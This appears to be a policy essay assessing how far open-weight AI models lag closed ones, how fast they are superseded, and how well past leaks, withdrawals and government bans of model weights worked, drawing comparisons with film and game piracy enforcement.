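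Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American developers do, and that closed models have useful qualities the tests miss.

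In mid-2026 the lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, which are harder to train for, and 4 to 6 months on public tests. Secret tests can exaggerate the lag, though, because their owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

Almost all these estimates measure from the date a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. A government that wants warning of what will soon be freely available has to consider unreleased models, though a customer choosing a model today can ignore them. The government may be able to get early access to these models.

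The lag has shortened since 2024, but not steadily. On the general index it was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and between 2 and 3.5 months for the leading open models of early summer 2026. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new type. They took 8.5 months for reasoning models and, for the agents that came later, 4.8 months by one comparison and 6 by another. Cloutier and colleagues call this a halving, but by these figures the cut is 30 to 44 per cent.

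Past lags do not guarantee how soon an open model will match today's best closed one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat it. About five months later, in September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells a closed rival to GLM-5.3, but the finding fits the other estimates. For planning defences, four months is a safer assumption than seven.

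### The same model after one year and after two

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a government bans the best open model today, when it is 8 points behind the best closed one, and both trends continue.

| Points behind | Today | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best closed model | 8 | 22 | 36 |
| The best open model, if new ones keep the same gap | 0 | 14 | 28 |
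| The best open model, if nobody releases a better one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024 scores 129.4, 22 points below Kimi K2.6. GPT-4 from June 2023 scores 121.8, 36 points below GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2. Few people would choose GPT-4 today for work that GPT-5.5 can do, so after two years the banned model would have lost most of its appeal to anyone with access to current models.

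The table is approximate. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, but Epoch's average lag is four months. Scores rise in jumps when new models come out, so a lag measured between release dates can be shorter than one calculated from a steady rate.

The same calculation can be made with task length, measured in hours of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months on this measure, and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The best open model would then manage about 7 hours (12 ÷ 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)).

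If the doubling continued, closed models would reach tasks of about 54 hours after one year and 247 hours, or six working weeks, after two. The banned model would still complete seven-hour tasks as often as before. A company choosing software would consider it obsolete, but a criminal whose job takes five hours would not need a better model.

### How quickly users leave an old model

Few published figures measure how fast a model's downloads fall after its successor appears. The nearest evidence is about which company's models people use. According to Mozilla's report, Google received the most weekly requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a name in their software, so they probably switch faster than most users.

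New models arrive quickly. The timeline that Lambert showed a Harvard class in *Open Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August among the important open releases of 2026. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together now release a leading model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first years of chatbots.

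But a business that has built a model into a working product has less reason to switch to a newer one, because it has already tested the old model and the new one may behave differently. Google's BERT, a small language model from 2018, was still getting tens of millions of downloads a month on Hugging Face in 2025, mostly because developers had built it into other software. Automatic downloads inflate that number, but many programs clearly still use it.

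An assessor can get better evidence for a particular model by recording its past-month downloads on Hugging Face before and after a successor's release, to see how far they fall. The successor's download count helps to show whether users have switched to it or just stopped using the original. Downloads of derivatives need counting too, because people may move from the original to a compressed copy.

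### What copy protection teaches about delay

Films and songs lose value much more slowly than AI models. Luminate, which compiles data for the American music charts, classes music more than 18 months old as catalogue, and catalogue made up nearly three quarters of American music consumption in 2024. People still pay to hear a 1975 album, so its record company has a reason to remove pirated copies. Games are more like AI models, since many make most of their sales in their first months and are then replaced by newer ones.

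William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, measured how piracy affects sales of PC games protected by Denuvo, a program that publishers add to prevent copying. Hackers break it on some games within days and on others much later or never. TweakTown quotes him as saying that he exploits "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the timing of a crack is largely random, a researcher can compare the cracked game's sales with those of similar games whose protection still holds and attribute the difference to piracy.

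He studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022. Steam doesn't publish sales, so he estimated revenue from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. The comparison would be unfair if hackers targeted the most expensive or popular games first, but heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that neither price nor user ratings explained how soon a game's protection failed.

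WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives the losses below. The last column applies them to a game that would otherwise earn $10 million.

| When hackers break the protection | Revenue lost | Loss on a $10 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% | $2 million |
| Six weeks after release | about 5% | $500,000 |
| Twelve weeks after release | near zero | near zero |

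Protection that lasts six weeks avoids three quarters of the revenue loss from piracy. Notebookcheck reports that publishers who removed Denuvo after the twelfth week lost almost nothing. Reviews and player counts are imperfect substitutes for sales, and the sample contains only games whose publishers thought protection worth paying for. Even so, the steady decline in losses is hard to explain unless most revenue comes in early.

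K3 was Moonshot's top model for about fourteen weeks, from the release of its weights until the release of K3.1 Pro's. A game earns most of its revenue in about the same time. Publishing a stolen closed model would cost its owner the most business in the first few months after the model's release. A leak a year later would cost far less, because customers would by then be paying for something better.

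Denuvo delays the first free copy of a game. The developer of an open-weight model can get a similar delay only by publishing the weights later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, and gave selected security firms early access. The two weeks added about 7 per cent to the six or seven months by which open models already trailed in hacking.

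### What defenders can do with the time

A delay is most useful when somebody uses it to prepare. AISI describes the lag as time for people who protect computer systems to use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the repair and users have to install it.

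For those 423 bugs, a few months made a lasting difference. An open model capable of finding them will arrive too late to exploit them, at least on computers with current software. A government that only slowed the spread of a dangerous model by half a year might still have prevented much of the harm, just as a publisher does well if Denuvo goes uncracked for three months.

The argument is weaker when the aim is to keep people from using Chinese models for everyday work. If an American ban removed K3.1 Pro tomorrow, law-abiding users could switch to Amazon's Ergo. Ergo is 84 days further behind by Raschka's figures, so the ban would set those users back by less than three months. The government would have to extend the ban to each new Chinese release to keep it effective. Interconnects argues that bans on strong open models are impossible to implement, because another country will eventually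 train and publish one. That may be too pessimistic about firms, which mostly obey the law.

If the producers stopped publishing, no newer files would replace the banned ones as they aged. Businesses would lose interest as closed models pulled 22 and then 36 points ahead, but criminals might not. A closed model's owner can refuse criminals' requests and close their accounts, so they compare the old file with other models that nobody supervises. The last row of the table shows no change in that comparison, and a copy of K3.1 Pro would remain among the best unsupervised models for as long as the halt lasted.

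### An old model against updated software

Epoch AI ran a test in autumn 2026 that shows how far newer software protects people from an existing model. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GLM-5.3 to use the published fixes to attack the current browser. The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The preparation cost Epoch over $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending.

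Those attacks go out of date much faster than GLM-5.3's ability to make new ones. Epoch told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October, protecting anyone who installed it. But GLM-5.3 can study the next published fix just as well as before, and software companies publish fixes all the time.

Ament and colleagues recommend shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. If a fix is public for seven days before users get it, an attacker who needs two days to prepare has five days left to attack, but if it is public for one day, only the fastest attempt would finish in time. Companies can also keep a fix private until the update is ready, so attackers can't give it to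 the model beforehand.

Users then have to install the update. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair, to protect people who are slow to update. A model that can work from the repaired code needs the report less, so this precaution is less useful than it was.

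So far, the harm to the public has been hard to detect. A comparison of polls from June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. However, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks by the second poll, and surveys of individuals may miss attacks on companies. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that little changed in the month after that release. By 30 October, after a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, he largely stood by his view, but nervously. He pointed out that an attacker who finds an exploit still has to bring a victim into contact with it.

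Software updates protect against an old model only on devices that receive them. A browser can update itself within days, but routers, hospital equipment and factory controllers often run the same software for a decade, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Biological defenses can be slower still. A vaccine can take years to develop and then has to reach people, so instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous long after newer models have overtaken the one that supplied them.

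## Checking the judgement against past leaks, withdrawals and shutdowns

Companies and governments have tried to withdraw or ban several sets of weights since 2023, and copies survived every attempt described here. We would expect this from the file sizes alone, since most of the models were smaller than a large video game and several ran on a home computer. The attempts differed more in how well they stopped ordinary people from finding a model and firms from using it. Piracy gives a baseline because film studios fought copying much harder than anyone has fought the spread of weights, and economists measured some of the results.

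### What enforcement did to DeCSS and pirate sites

In January 2000 eight film studios sued people who had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. A federal judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting the program or linking to copies elsewhere. He compared its spread to an epidemic in which each infected person infects others. Hundreds of websites already had the 60 KB file, and one American order couldn't reach them all. VLC, a free video player that began in France, still uses similar code to play encrypted DVDs.

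The film studios did much better against companies. 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops until federal courts stopped it in 2004, and the company closed that August. In 2009 a court barred RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, which copied discs to a hard drive. The law limited open use by firms even with a file this small, although it failed at the other two aims.

Closing a large pirate service can also raise studios' revenue. In January 2012 the American government shut Megaupload, a site that stored files for its users. Danaher and Smith (2013), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared countries where many people had used the site with countries where few had. A popular new film would raise sales in both groups, so a larger rise in the heavy-use countries suggested that the shutdown was the cause. Using weekly digital sales and rentals from three big studios, from September 2011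 to May 2012, they estimated that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent.

Next TV's *Digital Movie Revenue Climbed After U.S. Shut Down Megaupload* quotes the two economists cautioning that they had followed only 18 weeks after the shutdown, though the gain in digital revenue had not faded by then. They thought the closure had made piracy less convenient without stopping it, and that some people paid instead. Cinemas may not have gained. Tom's Hardware's *Research* describes a study of 1,344 films in 49 countries, in which box office revenue fell after the shutdown, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Revenue rose for films on more than 500 screens.

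German police closed kino.to, a popular site for pirated films, in June 2011, with much less effect. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses the browsing records of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom to compare the change in viewing in Germany with the change in the other three countries. Pirate viewing fell by about 30 per cent in the first four weeks, and licensed viewing rose by only about 2.5 per cent. Viewers then moved to other sites. An earlier version of the paper, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, adds that new sites appeared quickly and left the market more fragmented, so the next raid would have been harder.

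The two sites worked differently, which may explain much of the gap. Megaupload stored the files, and the arrests frightened competitors such as FileSonic, which switched off file sharing within days. Kino.to was mainly a catalogue of links to videos on other sites, so a successor needed only a new catalogue, and one opened within about a month. Germans also had few legal streaming services to switch to in 2011.

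A third test comes from Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in three waves. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each wave.

| Year | Sites blocked | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Pirate Bay alone | Visited other pirate sites and services that hide a user's location; no rise in legal viewing |
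| 2013 | 19 | Used legal services more, by about as much as in 2014 |
| 2014 | 53 | Pirated less and used legal subscription services 7 to 12 per cent more |

An order against Kimi K3 alone would resemble the 2012 block. To match the 2014 result, an enforcer would also have to remove K3's close substitutes, though the list of models would be shorter than the British list of sites.

### How the weights cases compare

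The sizes below assume 16 bits per weight for LLaMA and WizardLM-2 and 8 for DeepSeek's R1. The last two columns cover limiting easy access and limiting open use by firms.

| Case | Size | Easy access | Use by firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, leaked 2023 | 14 to 130 GB per model | Barely reduced | Mostly limited, by its licence |
| miqu, leaked 2024 | up to about 49 GB | Nobody tried | Nobody tried |
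| WizardLM-2, withdrawn 2024 | 282 GB | Back quickly | Not limited |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted 2024 | about 4 GB | Interrupted briefly | Not limited |
| VibeVoice, partly withdrawn 2025 | under 20 GB | Slightly reduced | Not limited |
| Models of real people on Civitai, removed 2025 | mostly under 1 GB each | Reduced | One site complied |
| DeepSeek, official bans 2025–26 | 671 GB for R1 | Nobody tried for the weights | Stopped only on government systems and contracts |

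### Two leaked models

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, its first family of large language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The whole family, with 7 to 65 billion weights per model, came to about 236 GB, which takes about five hours to download at 100 Mbit/s. Stored at 4 bits per weight, the smallest model took up 3.5 GB, and by mid-March people were running it on laptops.

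Meta sent GitHub its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. GitHub disabled a network of 403 repositories because Meta had alleged that most of the copies infringed as much as the original. But the notice targeted a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, and CyberScoop had already found the model on several torrents, which GitHub does not control.

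The licence had more effect on businesses. In May 2023 the startup MosaicML released MPT-7B, a model the same size as the smallest LLaMA, and advertised that firms could use it commercially, unlike LLaMA. MosaicML would have had little reason to advertise this if firms had been happy to use the leaked files. Still, firms had a replacement nine weeks after the leak, and training it had taken 9.5 days and about $200,000.

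In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Meta that anyone in the world could now get LLaMA "without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta gave up on keeping such models from the public and published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that most businesses could accept.

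The second leak was of miqu, a language model that an anonymous user posted on Hugging Face in January 2024. People who tested it suspected that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch, who runs the company, confirming that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to serve a few customers quickly and had given them a quantized copy with a watermark.

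The watermark did not prevent the leak, and Mistral barely tried to undo it. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution, but did not publicly demand the file's removal. Mistral had little to gain from a legal fight because the model was old and its successor was on sale.

Miqu also provides a check on the estimates of how much compression degrades a model. The largest leaked file used 5 to 6 bits per weight, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the model beat the leading open model of the time in most tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. People converted the files back to 16 bits, which could not restore the lost precision but let them fine-tune the model and merge it with others. Its lead was short, as Meta published Llama 3, including a 70-billion-weight version, in April 2024,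 eleven weeks after Mensch's confirmation.

### Developers who withdrew their own models

Microsoft's WizardLM-2 was available from its developer for only a few hours. A research team in Beijing published it in April 2024 without the approval of Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, which tests whether models can do harm. This account of the company's rules comes from an employee who spoke to The Information, as reported in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The team apologised the next day, saying it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test (Android Authority).

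404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face before Microsoft deleted it. The largest version had 141 billion weights and took up 282 GB. Downloading it would take more than six hours at 100 Mbit/s, so many home users could not have finished before the deletion. A company with a 10,000 Mbit/s connection needed about four minutes. K3 would take more than five times as long on either connection. A very large file therefore gives a developer some chance to withdraw a release before hobbyists can copy it, but almost none before firms can, and one finished copy is enough to restart the supply.

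The hosting company OctoAI was already offering WizardLM-2 8x22B when Microsoft withdrew the model. OctoAI kept selling access under a different name, marked as experimental, and published its own results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft had released the model under a standard open-source licence that it could not revoke for people who already had a copy. No government had ordered hosting companies to stop offering the model, so the case shows only what they do when a developer withdraws one.

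Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice, a model that turns text into speech, was less complete. The company published it on 25 August 2025 and removed the text-to-speech code from GitHub on 5 September, after it discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page, gives that explanation and also lists a new real-time speech model released that December. The weights of the original's smaller version stayed up, and their Hugging Face page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was still there in August 2026. The licence allowed copying, so other people could lawfully republish the deleted code. The withdrawal may have reassured the public, but people could still use the model to imitate voices.

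Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is harder to interpret. Runway, a video software company, published the image model in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak, then dropped the request. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection the developers had drawn the training data from. They recommended that hosts, where feasible, stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages in August 2024 and gave no public reason.

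Software that fetched the model by name stopped working until its users pointed it to another copy. Volunteers uploaded one to Hugging Face, which changed its own documentation to refer to that copy. The model takes up about 4 GB, runs on an old gaming card, and had thousands of derivatives and adapters that worked only with it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in use longer than language models usually do. When Runway deleted it, the model was nearly two years old and better image models had been available for at least a year, but people still downloaded it in large numbers because of its adapters and modest hardware needs. An assessor who relies on benchmark scores alone will misjudge how long people will keep using a small model with many derivatives.

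### A site that lost its payment processor

Civitai is a hub for image models. Most of its files are adapters, many of which taught an image model to draw one real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted nearly 35,000 such deepfake models on public sites, with almost 15 million downloads. Ninety-six per cent targeted women. Someone could make one from 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a home computer.

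In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped handling its payments because of sexual content on the site. Civitai then banned models of real people and told its users that new payment companies required the change. Payment companies got these models removed within days and without a court order, after years of complaints from victims and journalists had failed to do so.

Users moved some of the files to Hugging Face, where the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the removed models in July 2025. If most of the Oxford researchers' 35,000 models came from Civitai, about one in seven had reappeared on Hugging Face. This is a rough estimate because the two counts used different methods. Other copies probably went to places where nobody counted.

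Going by the estimates, removing these files from Civitai should have failed completely, because they are tiny and anyone can make a replacement from photographs. Copies did survive, but the removal probably put off casual users most. Civitai had also given people a search page, sample images and ratings, which a folder of files elsewhere does not offer. Putting off casual users matters for this kind of harm because the people who make sexual images of classmates or colleagues are often not very skilled or determined.

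### Official bans on DeepSeek

Most government bans on DeepSeek's models have applied to the government's own computers. After R1 came out in January 2025, the US Commerce Department, the Navy and New York State restricted its use (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one state order that covered state devices, contractors using state equipment, and anyone on state wireless networks. A visitor to a public building would break that order by opening the app on the building's Wi-Fi, but could lawfully open it outside on a mobile connection.

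Some governments restricted DeepSeek's app. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. People in both countries could still download R1's weights from Hugging Face, and American companies, including Microsoft, were selling access to the model from their own servers. The orders concerned the collection of users' data in China, which doesn't happen when the model runs on someone else's server.

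Congress's order that the Pentagon remove DeepSeek's AI within 30 days goes further. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (AGORA) bars contractors from using it to carry out Pentagon contracts, though they may use it for other work. The Secretary of Defense can grant exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and essential missions. Section 6604 of the same act keeps DeepSeek off the intelligence agencies' systems.

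Congress defined the banned models by developer. The ban covers anything from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, or from a company in which High Flyer owns at least 20 per cent. It does not mention models that others make from DeepSeek's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published one called R1 1776, which it had trained further to answer questions about China that R1 avoided. A contractor could argue that the ban does not cover R1 1776 because Perplexity developed it, but a Pentagon lawyer could still count DeepSeek as the developer.

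The Department of Homeland Security closed part of this gap for civilian agencies. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order that also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had to remove them immediately or ask for an exception within 60 days. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the government published it on 20 October. If the 60 days ran from that first date, the deadline passed four weeks before publication.

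*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking those third-party products as a major challenge. An agency may not know that a supplier's software runs on a modified Chinese model. It can ask the supplier, which has a strong reason to answer truthfully if it wants another contract. It could also use the tests that identify derivative models from their answers, though those tests make errors.

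Removing a model should at least be cheaper than removing equipment. Sharma notes that Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese hardware from rural telephone networks, and that approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. The work is still unfinished after six years. An agency that uses a DeepSeek model through a hosting service may only have to switch to another model and test that its software still works.

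Private use of DeepSeek continued, and it overtook Google on OpenRouter in August 2026, more than six months after the Pentagon's deadline. That doesn't count against the bans, because neither Congress nor Homeland Security had tried to reduce private use. A government can most easily stop its own employees and contractors from using a model, and the model's size hardly matters, because the government already controls the computers and the contracts.

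Sharma describes how Malaysia announced in 2025 that it would run DeepSeek on Huawei's chips as a national AI system, then retracted the announcement within a day under pressure from Washington. The retraction does not show whether the project ended.

### A leak of ordinary code

Anthropic also had a leak in 2026, but of source code, not weights. Heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* reports that on 31 March a security specialist, Chaofan Shou, pointed out that the company had published a file from which anyone could reconstruct the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Inside Claude Code*, another DeepLearning.AI article, puts the code at more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files and says that people copied it more than 40,000 times. The file was about 60 MB, which takes about five seconds to download at 100 Mbit/s.

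Anthropic sent GitHub copyright notices, and GitHub disabled a network of over 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). GitHub applied the same rule as it had for Meta, which lets one complaint cover a whole network of copies if the sender says that most of them infringe. This time the disabled repositories included some that had copied only Anthropic's public documentation. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked 512,000 Lines of Claude Code Source* says that the company retracted most of the notices and kept 96. If that is right, only about 1 per cent of the disabled repositories were still targeted after the correction. A hub that scanned for derivatives would risk the same kind of mistake.

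A developer also used AI tools to rewrite the program in Python, and the new version quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub. Anthropic's notices covered copies of the original code, but it was much less clear whether they could legally cover a rewrite. Rewriting half a million lines used to take a team many months. AI tools have made this much faster, so ordinary code is now harder to suppress than it was in the days of DeCSS. The nearest equivalent for weights is distillation, which usually produces a worse model.

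In other ways the leaked code was less valuable than leaked weights. Claude Code relies on a model on Anthropic's servers, so anyone with the source code still needed an account or another model to use it, whereas people with LLaMA's weights needed nothing more from Meta. Anthropic also updates the tool constantly, so the leaked version was soon out of date. A leak of Claude's weights would have been far more serious, and the leak of 60 MB of code is weak evidence of how such a leak would go.

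### What these cases leave untested

The largest model that a developer tried to withdraw in these cases was WizardLM-2, which is less than a fifth of K3's size. Compressed to 4 bits, it was about 70 GB, and enthusiasts ran it on well-equipped home computers. R1 is bigger, but nobody tried to remove its weights from public access. No state has yet tried hard to suppress a model that needs a data centre, so the prediction that hardware would help an enforcer against the largest models rests on arithmetic and on how hosting companies usually respond to orders.

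The companies also made little effort to suppress the weights. Microsoft left part of VibeVoice online, Mistral's chief asked for credit, and Meta decided within months to give its next model away. None of them did anything like the Megaupload raid, which involved arrests and seized servers and had a measurable effect where smaller actions often did not. The weights cases are good evidence that a half-hearted withdrawal fails, but we can infer little from them about what would happen if a determined government threatened hosting companies with prosecution.

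Nobody has measured the effects of removing models as Danaher and his colleagues did for films. A surviving copy shows that removal didn't eliminate the model, but it doesn't show how many people gave up looking for it. Researchers could fill part of this gap by using the hubs' figures to compare monthly downloads of a removed model and its derivatives with those of similar models that stayed up. Civitai's ban on models of real people would suit such a study because the site kept other adapters.

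The list of cases is also skewed towards failed suppression, because people notice the leaks that spread. A developer who deleted a model before anyone downloaded it would leave little trace, and a spy agency that stole a closed model would not announce the theft.

The closest thing to forceful state action was the June 2026 order against Anthropic's two closed models, which worked at once because one company held the weights. An order barring American clouds from hosting K3 would be a much better test, because foreign hosts could keep offering it. If most of the American clouds' customers moved to those hosts, as kino.to's users moved to other piracy sites, the hardware barrier would be much weaker than calculated. If most of them switched to another model or paid for a closed one, the order would have worked as well as the British courts' blocking of 53 sites, for as long as no equivalent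 model replaced K3.
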